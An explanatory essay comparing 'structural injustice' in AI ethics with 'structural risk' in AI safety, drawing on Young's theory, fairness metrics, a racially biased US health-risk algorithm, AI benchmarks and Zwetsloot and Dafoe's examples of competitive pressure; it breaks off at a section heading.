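# Structural injustice in AI ethics and structural risk in AI safety

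## What do the two phrases mean, and where did they come from?

"Structural injustice" and "structural risk" refer to harms that no single wrongdoer causes. In AI ethics, structural injustice usually means disadvantage that institutions keep reproducing while most of the people in them follow the rules. In AI safety, structural risk usually means danger that arises from competition or from interactions among many actors, and that no one actor could remove by behaving better. The two phrases reflect similar intuitions, but they have different origins, and the people who use them mostly publish in different places.

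### The two communities

AI ethics is the study of how AI systems affect people, and especially which people they disadvantage. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces it to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Its two main conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, both began in 2018. A typical paper might examine whether a hiring tool treats one group worse than another, or what people can do when an automated system refuses them credit.

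AI safety is the study of how AI systems might fail, be misused or escape human control, often with a focus on catastrophes. Some of the problems it studies date back to mid-twentieth-century control theory. According to Bristow and colleagues, many people now in the field joined it because they wanted to reduce existential risk, which in this debate mostly means the risk of human extinction. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears in preprints and blog posts.

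Both labels cover a range of views, which can be easy to miss when the two camps argue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already causing. Such exchanges led to a picture of two opposed camps, which Bristow and colleagues consider a stereotype. They also distrust the labels. Concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people the police stop.

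Even in stereotype, AI ethicists and AI safety researchers both think structurally about some things and not about others. The stereotypical ethicist blames social inequality for what AI does, but holds developers responsible for what they build and thinks they have plenty of room to choose. The stereotypical safety researcher sees the problem as technical, but believes that geopolitics and economic competition partly determine the outcome, whatever developers want.

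### Structure, agency and the missing culprit

Social scientists use "agency" for what people choose to do, and "structure" for the rules, incentives, resources and positions that shape what they can do. When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, agency explains most of what happened, because a different choice by that driver would have prevented the injury. In rush-hour gridlock, each driver takes what looks like the quickest way home, everyone arrives late, and the queue would be no shorter if any one of them had gone by train. To explain the jam, one has to look at structure: the road layout, the office hours, the price of parking and the distance between homes and jobs.

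The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues in his chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024) that a traffic jam is a structural harm but hardly an injustice. To count as an injustice, there must be some reason to think the harm wrongs the people who suffer it, for instance that it falls on a group already badly off. Most writers start from the political theorist Iris Marion Young's definition, which Wolff quotes in its 2011 form. Under this definition, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or a wide range of opportunities. These processes consist mostly of permitted and ordinary actions.

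Structural risk is possible harm from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems. A harm counts as structural if changing one agent's behaviour alone would not have prevented it. This counterfactual test comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They compare the situation to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

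Both definitions depend on the absence of a single culprit. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes the scarcity of decent affordable housing as an injustice that does not come from "one or a few specifiable perpetrators". Similarly, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, writes that "structural", as used in AI safety, suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

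The lack of a single culprit means something slightly different in the two cases. Young is concerned with blame, and with the fact that no one can trace a particular person's hardship to a particular act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are concerned with whether changing one person's behavior would have prevented the harm. A driver who knowingly blocks a junction in a jam that would have formed anyway is at fault, but the jam still passes this counterfactual test for a structural harm. The lack of a single culprit also doesn't show that everyone is innocent, since a hundred drivers may all have blocked junctions.

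### How injustice became "structural"

The idea of structural injustice is much older than the phrase. Wolff finds it in Mary Astell, who asked in 1700 why all women are slaves if men are born free. In the same volume, the philosopher Lewis Gordon finds it in anti-slavery and anti-colonial writing, including that of W. E. B. Du Bois.

The modern vocabulary starts to form in 1967 with *Black Power*, in which Stokely Carmichael (later Kwame Ture) and Charles Hamilton distinguished individual racism from institutional racism, using examples from Birmingham, Alabama. Their example of individual racism was white terrorists bombing a black church, which most of society deplored. Their example of institutional racism was the death of five hundred black babies in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. The philosopher David Estlund thinks their term anticipated the general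 idea of structural injustice (*What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, colloquium draft, 2020).

Two years later, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung did something similar with the word "violence". *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung 1969) defines violence as whatever keeps people's actual bodily and mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis is violence today, when modern medicine exists, but was not in the eighteenth century, when it was probably unavoidable. Galtung called violence personal when someone commits it and structural when no one does. One husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, while a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance are a case of structural violence. To avoid overusing the word "violence", he sometimes called the structural kind "social injustice", so both words of the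 later phrase "structural injustice" already appear in his paper.

The earliest printed use of "structural injustice" that Estlund could find is in a *New York Times* report of 28 October 1971 on the world Synod of Bishops in Rome. The newspaper reported that delegates were coming to think the Catholic Church should widen its understanding of sin to include the "structural" injustice of institutions that many people assume to be morally neutral. A week earlier, on 21 October, Candido Mendes had given the bishops an address, which a Philippine church bulletin printed as *Development and Structural Injustices* (1971). In their final text, the *Synodal document on the justice in the world*, the bishops wrote of people "oppressed by unjust systems and structures". Estlund draws from the episode what he calls the culprit problem: "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" The problem is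 easy to see when an institution is called sinful, but it also arises without the theology.

Young developed a secular theory of structural injustice in her 2003 lecture and later work, and Maeve McKeown's survey *Structural injustice* (2021) credits her with popularising the phrase. In the lecture, Young builds her notion of structure from John Rawls, the sociologists Peter Blau and Anthony Giddens, and Jean-Paul Sartre. The dates do not show that earlier uses of the phrase influenced her. She says readers may replace "structural" with "systemic" if it helps them, but she avoids "system" because it suggests something more bounded and unified than the social relations she has in mind.

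### How risk became "structural"

The phrase "structural risk" has a short history in AI safety. In February 2019 Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, published their essay on the website Lawfare. Analysts at the time sorted dangers from AI into misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add the incentives and environments that push even careful people towards causing harm. They called this perspective structural because it concerns what social scientists often call "structure". They did not mention Young. If the two phrases have a common origin, it is the old debate in social science about structure and agency, which Young also drew on through Giddens.

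They came close to her subject once. Arguing that AI policy needed social scientists and historians, they pointed out that many of these scholars spend their careers studying harms that nobody need have intended, such as climate change, segregation and war. Segregation is a clear case of structural injustice. But in the next paragraph they gave "accidental algorithmic bias" as an example of a risk that a single company or country can suitably deal with. Many people in AI ethics would instead put biased algorithms first on a list of structural problems.

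People in AI safety have also been unsure how firm that line is meant to be. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risk primarily as a perspective, which can also be applied to accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post's author later said in the comments that the term mostly adds confusing abstraction, and that it may be enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, often all three together.

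The safety term entered AI ethics within the year. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), who worked at the London company Cervest, wrote about climate and food in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*. They criticised AI ethics for taking an "agency" approach, which meant fixing the algorithm or holding the responsible party to account. They took their alternative, a "structural" approach, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, along with the remark that AI systems both shape their environment and are shaped by it. They did not draw on Young.

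Their main example is a hypothetical AI platform that correctly forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. No one misuses the forecast, but prices rise, growers hoard, and the roughly 820 million people who already lack secure access to food suffer. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also worried that commercial climate forecasts would protect those who could pay and leave everyone else exposed. The vocabulary came from AI safety, but the worry that some people are deprived while others gain is close to Young's.

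### "Systemic risk"

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues called the dangers themselves "systemic risks", a near-synonym that has since spread through policy documents with more than one meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This is the report's third category, after malicious use and malfunctions, and comprises effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking in people who rely on AI tools. The category resembles structural risk, but its definition depends on how widely people use the technology and includes no counterfactual test. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as well.

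Bengio and colleagues warn in a note that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. While drafting the EU's code of practice for these models, negotiators disagreed over whether the term should mean mainly the extreme dangers familiar from AI safety or give equal weight to other kinds of risk. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the code of July 2025 is a compromise that mentions fundamental rights in general terms but specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues classify none of these as "systemic", because they treat loss of control as a malfunction and the other three as malicious use.

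### How far apart the communities are

The best measurement so far is in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who collected 3,555 papers: 1,775 from the two AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 on AI safety from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores below 3 count as low and the rest as high, so the two scales give four modes.

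| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side but measure it as a pair of low scores. A paper on the inner circuits of a language model that has no occasion to mention fairness will count as disengaged without any such refusal. The figures on cross-reference are clearer, with 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referring to the other field. Open hostility is rare, though ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to show it (1.48% against 0.34%).

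The two fields work on many of the same problems, though they say little about each other. Both want to explain what models do, doubt that benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and find present governance inadequate. Their words differ more than their problems do, and "injustice" is among the terms that occur almost only on the ethics side. Of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about one in seven discusses the idea that racing makes safety a collective-action problem, which many parties must act together to solve. These papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and differ mainly over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible. Only six papers discuss whether AI systems that are individually safe are also safe together. Both themes are structural, so the fields share some subject matter here, but very few people are writing about it.

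The scores deserve some caution. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the higher figures do not come from an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 papers were randomly sampled from the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. A second model identified the themes, and no one compared its coding with an independent human reading.

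Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's omissions probably matter more. They excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into the safety field and is the most likely place to find work that connects the field to AI ethics, so the two fields may be closer than the study found. They also did not cover forums such as LessWrong, where AI safety researchers have argued over what "structural risk" means.

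## How can institutions produce injustice when no one is at fault, and what does AI add?

Young opens her 2003 lecture with the story of Sandy, an invented but typical American. Sandy is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought the city building where she rents and plans to convert it into condominiums. At first she hardly minds, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus.

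She looks for somewhere closer to the mall, but most homes there are single-family houses and the few flats are very expensive. The suburban flats she can afford are mostly on the other side of the city. An agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. Since she will need a car wherever she lives, she spends her savings on a down payment for one. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where she will sleep in the living room. The landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is typical there. Sandy no longer has the money, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

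### How ordinary actions add up

Nobody in the story breaks the law or mistreats Sandy. Young explains the outcome through social positions, such as tenant, landlord, mortgage lender or zoning official, each with its own options and limits. Another low-paid mother without a car would face much the same choices, whatever her character. The head of a zoning board is also constrained, but has far more room to act.

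Many of Sandy's constraints, such as the routes of the motorway and the rail lines, come from planning decisions that may be decades old, though they look like plain facts about the city. Young borrows Sartre's term "practico-inert" for these effects of past actions that still limit what people can do.

Sandy also helps maintain the pattern that hurts her. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because her job is there and partly because most people think suburbs are more comfortable. When enough families act on that belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less pleasant. Rents then rise in the places most people prefer. Young takes from Giddens the idea that people reproduce a structure by acting sensibly within it.

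The housing shortage results from many such decisions. Young professionals want to live near the city centre, which gives investors a reason to fund developers and developers a reason to buy old buildings. All of them act legally and for ordinary reasons, and many would regret the result if they saw it. The shortage then becomes one of the conditions under which the next people buy, sell and rent.

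Under Young's later definition, structural injustice exists only when the processes that threaten one group with deprivation also widen the opportunities of others. In Sandy's city, the condominium buyers get a home near the centre and the developer makes a profit. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), says Sandy's situation is unjust partly because she lives in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that led to it. Benefiting doesn't make anyone guilty, but it helps explain why the arrangement lasts, since those best placed to change it often have little reason to.

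### Wrongdoing, policy and bad luck

If a landlord had turned Sandy away for being a single mother, she would have a complaint against him. Young accepts that such wrongs happen, and she blames banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay. But a city without any of these wrongs could still be short of affordable housing. Sandy's own landlord could have refused to sell, but neither law nor custom requires an owner to make sure former tenants find somewhere else to live.

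Structural injustice also differs from a discriminatory policy. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) gives the example of rules that bar Black or Jewish people from owning or renting homes in certain neighbourhoods. Specific people write such a policy, and a government can repeal it. No rule singles out Sandy, but the deposit and the subsidy queue, which apply to everyone, combine to harm people in her position.

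Young also denies that Sandy is just unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. In a city with a healthy market economy and no large non-profit housing sector, a shortage of affordable homes is predictable. Somebody was going to lose their home, although nobody could have known it would be Sandy. Young admits in a footnote that she has no space to defend this distinction between social causes and bad luck. It needs a defence because the two often mix, as when people who have to work outdoors are in more danger from lightning.

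If the shortage is predictable, someone may have been able to prevent it. McKeown divides structural injustice into three types, which Browne and McKeown summarise in the introduction to their volume. It is "pure" when nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it. It is "avoidable" when powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but fail to, and "deliberate" when they keep it going because they benefit. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable because rich states have the means to end it. On this view, Sandy's government may be to blame even if her landlord is not.

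Browne prefers not to divide the concept. She suggests that untraceability could be a defining feature of structural injustice, and looks at how a harm can change from structural to fault-based. This is useful for AI because auditing an algorithm can sometimes trace a harm that nobody could trace before.

### Young's objection to distribution

Young thinks justice is primarily about how institutions work together, and whether they protect people from domination and give them the chance to develop and use their abilities. She objects to theories of justice that look only at who ends up with how much. If the city paid Sandy's deposit of three months' rent, she would get the flat, but the zoning, bus routes and developers' incentives would stay the same, and another tenant would soon be in her position.

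*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) uses Young's earlier work to explain what a focus on distribution leaves out. Oppression stops people from developing their skills or expressing themselves where others will listen, and domination stops them from helping to decide the rules they live under. For example, a tenant whose generous subsidy pays for comfortable housing might still have no say in what the city builds.

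A defender of distributive justice could reply that societies distribute power and opportunity too, so a broad enough theory would cover all of this. Rawls, the best-known theorist of distributive justice, also made the "basic structure" of society his subject. Young quotes him on this and complains mainly that he says little about what structure is. This narrows the disagreement, but it becomes sharper when people turn a theory of distribution into a formula, because a formula can include only what someone has decided to measure.

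### Fairness metrics and the case of Mandy

Researchers in algorithmic fairness write formulas to test whether automated decisions treat groups equally. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most of these formulas are distributive, meaning that they measure how either a good, such as loans, or the accuracy of predictions is distributed across groups.

One of these metrics, equal error rates, became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled white defendants low-risk more than one and a half times as often as Black defendants.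 Equal error rates would rule out both gaps. For any two groups A and B, the metric requires:

- P(high risk | did not reoffend, A) = P(high risk | did not reoffend, B)
- P(low risk | reoffended, A) = P(low risk | reoffended, B)

COMPAS's defenders preferred a different metric, calibration, and the tool did well by it. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

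Equal error rates can leave existing inequality in place, as an invented example from lending shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in each of two neighbourhoods. In the richer one 800 would repay, and in the poorer one only 400 would, because rents there have risen much faster than wages. In both places, the lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would default.

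| | Richer area | Poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 400 |
| Would default | 200 | 600 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Approved and would default | 20 | 60 |
| All approved | 740 | 420 |
| Share of approved who would repay | 97% | 86% |

The model passes, since its error rates are the same in both areas. But it approves far fewer people in the poorer area, and approval there is a less reliable sign that someone will repay. Lin and Chen point out that no algorithm can satisfy all the proposed fairness metrics at once, so someone has to choose between them. The formula also takes the repayment figures as given, with no term for the rents that made them so different or for what happens to the 60 people with loans they cannot repay. Naudts adds that such metrics cover only the people who were in a position to apply.

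Kasirzadeh makes the same point with a variation on Sandy's story. Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a large technology company has pushed up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she applies for a bank loan. The technology company's software decides who gets a loan, and public pressure has led the company to make it meet an "equality of opportunity" metric. This metric usually requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, which is half of what equal error rates require. Mandy receives the maximum loan, and the company boasts that it has "operationalized social justice". But she still cannot afford to live in the city, and Kasirzadeh expects her to fall into debt and end up worse off.

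Kasirzadeh thinks the fairness of the loan matters little as long as the company keeps contributing to the conditions that made Mandy need it. The proposed remedy draws on Young's idea of forward-looking responsibility.

The example shows that a decision can satisfy a fairness metric and still do harm. It is less convincing as an argument against distribution in general, because a rent subsidy is also a distribution and might have helped Mandy. A loan was probably the wrong thing to give her, and a lender who checked whether she could afford it might have refused. Kasirzadeh also says that a very powerful company helped cause Mandy's situation, along with the mayor and the city council, so it looks more like McKeown's avoidable type of structural injustice than the pure type.

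### The US health-risk algorithm

Mandy's story is invented, but researchers have measured a similar problem in American health care. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

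Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it.

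Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on places with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are percentages of the selected group, but Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, mistake them for the proportions of Black patients who received help and who should have received it.

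The tool did not use race as an input. It used insurance claims from one year to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next, and treated high cost as a sign of high need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Anyone who checked only the tool's calibration for cost would have found little wrong with it.

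Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other will cost $8,200 because she sees specialists less often. A tool that predicts both costs correctly will rank her below the other patient, alongside people who are healthier than she is.

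All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or to take time away from work and children. Race may also matter more directly, through discrimination, poor communication or distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Himmelreich and Lim add that white patients in many parts of the US live closer to medical services. Some of these causes involve prejudice, but others would operate without it.

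### What changing the target fixed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows who scored in the top 3%, and how much of the hospital's costs and illness those patients accounted for.

| What the model predicted | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
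| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, made much less difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

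The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. They tested the change only on existing data and still had to put it into practice.

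The new target did nothing about the lower spending. A better score can move a patient up the queue for a programme, but it doesn't bring a clinic closer or give her time off work to visit one. The new target may still underestimate some people's needs, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have them.

Later work suggests that the wider problem is far from solved. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), one organisation that pays for health care described algorithms as part of "almost every aspect of our business". *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) reports that some medical societies have responded to concerns about bias by removing race from their formulas. Removing race would not have helped here, because the tool never used it.

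*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models in use are biased. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, argue that most technical work has tried to correct models, with few substantial efforts to correct the data. They propose a metric, AEquity, based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more data. Such metrics can help find problems in a dataset, but someone still has to work out whether the cause is the data collection or the health system itself.

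### Could one vendor have prevented it?

The 84% reduction counts against calling this harm structural, because one company could remove most of the measured bias by changing one target. Obermeyer and colleagues call such biases "fixable". Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, a harm that one agent could have prevented is not structural. Calling this harm structural might also give the company an excuse.

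Himmelreich and Lim nevertheless treat the case as a clear structural injustice, because structural features best explain why spending on Black patients was lower. They are right about the explanation, but it doesn't show that nobody could have prevented the harm. Unequal access to care made cost a misleading target, and the company could have chosen a different one.

The vendor could have fixed most of the problem with the ranking, but it could not have closed the gap in spending on equally sick patients, which existed before the tool and remained after the correction. The tool turned that gap into a new inequality in who gets a nurse and extra appointments.

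Choosing cost as the target was also common practice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. If this vendor alone had switched to predicting illness, patients at other hospitals would have seen no change, and its product might have looked worse by the industry's standard. In the experiment, the patients whom the illness model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for those the cost model ranked highest.

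So the objection works for this tool's ranking, but not for the unequal access behind it. The industry's habit of predicting cost is an intermediate case. It fits McKeown's "avoidable" type well, because no single vendor could have ended it, but a professional body or a large group of buyers perhaps could have. Blame can also change over time. A vendor might reasonably have missed the problem before 2019, but had much less excuse after a well-known study of it.

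The case also shows what AI can add to an existing injustice. The software applied one questionable assumption to a very large number of people. The effect could also reinforce itself, because the programmes increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care, and patients who miss out on them may have lower costs and therefore lower scores the following year. But the software left a record of its inputs and target, so researchers could find and measure the error. That would have been harder if thousands of doctors had made the same mistake separately.

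### Other uses of the theory

Lin and Chen argue that AI can worsen inequality at every stage of its development, starting with the choice of problem. In the US, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell disease, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. The data can also be unrepresentative, since most of the medical data used to train AI in the US come from three states. Even a good tool may have unequal effects in use. A well-funded hospital might use it to assist its doctors, while a poorer one might have to use it in place of a doctor, however well it performs.

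Lin and Chen count AI bias as a structural injustice that arises when a system and its social surroundings together deepen existing inequalities. Whether a system is biased therefore depends partly on where and how people use it, so the same software could be biased in one hospital and harmless in another. Unlike a fairness metric, their approach can also lead to the conclusion that nobody should build or use AI for a particular purpose.

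Himmelreich and Lim raise a problem for the usual idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. Suppose an employer hires Emily over Lakisha because Emily has better qualifications. In an unjust society, it is hard to know whether Emily would have had this advantage in a just one, and so whether the two are alike in the ways that matter. They also stress that small disadvantages add up. Missing out on one health programme may make little difference to a patient, but it matters more to one who already lives far from a hospital and has trouble getting doctors to listen.

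Naudts pays more attention to power and representation. A hiring algorithm affects who gets a job and the many other opportunities that a job opens up. Systems can also misrepresent people even when the material results are good, and the people they classify usually have little say over the categories.

Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge that sceptics see structural injustice as a loose set of conjectures without clear causal mechanisms. The health-risk case answers them well, because the researchers could measure the difference in spending and show how it affected the scores. Not every application of the theory has evidence that strong.

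### AI benchmarks as structural injustice

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's theory to AI research. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that researchers use to compare AI systems. High scores bring prestige, citations and customers, so researchers have good reason to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Competing has become more expensive, and well-funded laboratories now collect more of these rewards and create a growing share of the popular benchmarks.

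Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in this system:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to improve the scores, but large companies are best placed to profit from the results.
- **Marginalisation:** laboratories without enough computing power cannot compete, and work on less common languages gets little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** users have to trust scores they cannot check, and researchers compete on terms they did not set.
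- **Cultural imperialism:** benchmarks that mostly reflect Western knowledge pass as neutral.

The fifth face is violence, which they mention only briefly. They classify the injustice as avoidable, because most people involved mean well but influential companies have the power to change the system.

Their strongest evidence is about benchmark quality. They cite a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half either used a contested definition of what they were measuring or didn't define it. Slightly under half had no reported justification or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Kraft and other colleagues had also examined 20 question-answering datasets, several of which over-represented men and Western places.

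There is less evidence of oppression, because Branford and Kraft do not measure how many researchers lose funding or abandon a line of work because of benchmarks. The situation of a skilled researcher whose benchmark nobody adopts is also very different from Sandy's. Young used "powerlessness" to describe people without professional status, and Branford and Kraft admit that they are stretching the idea. Their argument is more persuasive for people who write and label test data, often for low and unstable pay, and for speakers of languages that the main benchmarks neglect.

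In some of their examples, someone is also to blame. Meta's former chief AI scientist said that the company's results for its Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit", and OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, without at first disclosing it. These cases resemble the banks and negligent landlords in Sandy's city, whom Young was willing to blame. But even if everyone were honest, laboratories would have a reason to chase scores, because a laboratory that ignored the leaderboards would lose attention and customers to its competitors.

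## How can competition make AI dangerous when no one intends harm?

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a technical accident.

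Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash to show what analysts miss when they sort dangers from AI into misuse and accidents. Both labels describe only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or a system behaves in a way nobody intended. People then look for remedies at that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. After the crash, this approach might have led to a better vision system, but the next team under the same pressure might still have switched off the brake.

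Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore also ask how existing incentives affect what people do with AI, as they did at Uber, and how AI changes those incentives.

The Uber crash had structural causes, but it was not a structural harm under their own counterfactual test, because one team could probably have prevented the death by leaving the car's automatic emergency braking on. That change would not have removed the pressure on other teams.

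States face the same kind of pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An adversary could reason the same way, and each could then treat the other's preparations as grounds for its own. A government can regulate all the companies in its country, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that states have no such authority above them, which makes the international problem harder.

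### How AI can change incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as an example of a technology that changed incentives. Armies mobilised by train, and the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited risked facing a neighbour whose army was already in place, so even one that wanted only to defend itself had a reason to move early. Its neighbours could not be sure that its purpose was defensive. On this account, the railways helped turn a crisis into a very large war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

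For example, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons deters attack if enough of them would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. It therefore hides its missiles on submarines and mobile launchers or protects them in other ways. If AI made it much easier to combine data from many sensors and track these weapons, a state might fear losing them all at once. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to escalate before its rival did. AI would thus have made war more likely, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

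Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. The scenario also shows how much the counterfactual test depends on the details. If one state could prove it had given up tracking its rival's submarines, the rival would have less to fear. But the first state's own weapons would still be exposed, and it would struggle to prove that it had given up a piece of software.

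They mention similar effects elsewhere. If AI helps attackers more than defenders in cyberspace, states will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts. If it favours large companies, markets may become monopolies. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, calls such cases "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", because the final step towards the harm need not involve an AI system.

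The Uber crash is well documented, but the railway account is disputed and the nuclear scenario has not happened. Together, these examples give good reason to ask about incentives, but they provide little evidence of how much of the danger from AI comes from incentives.

### Google DeepMind's definition

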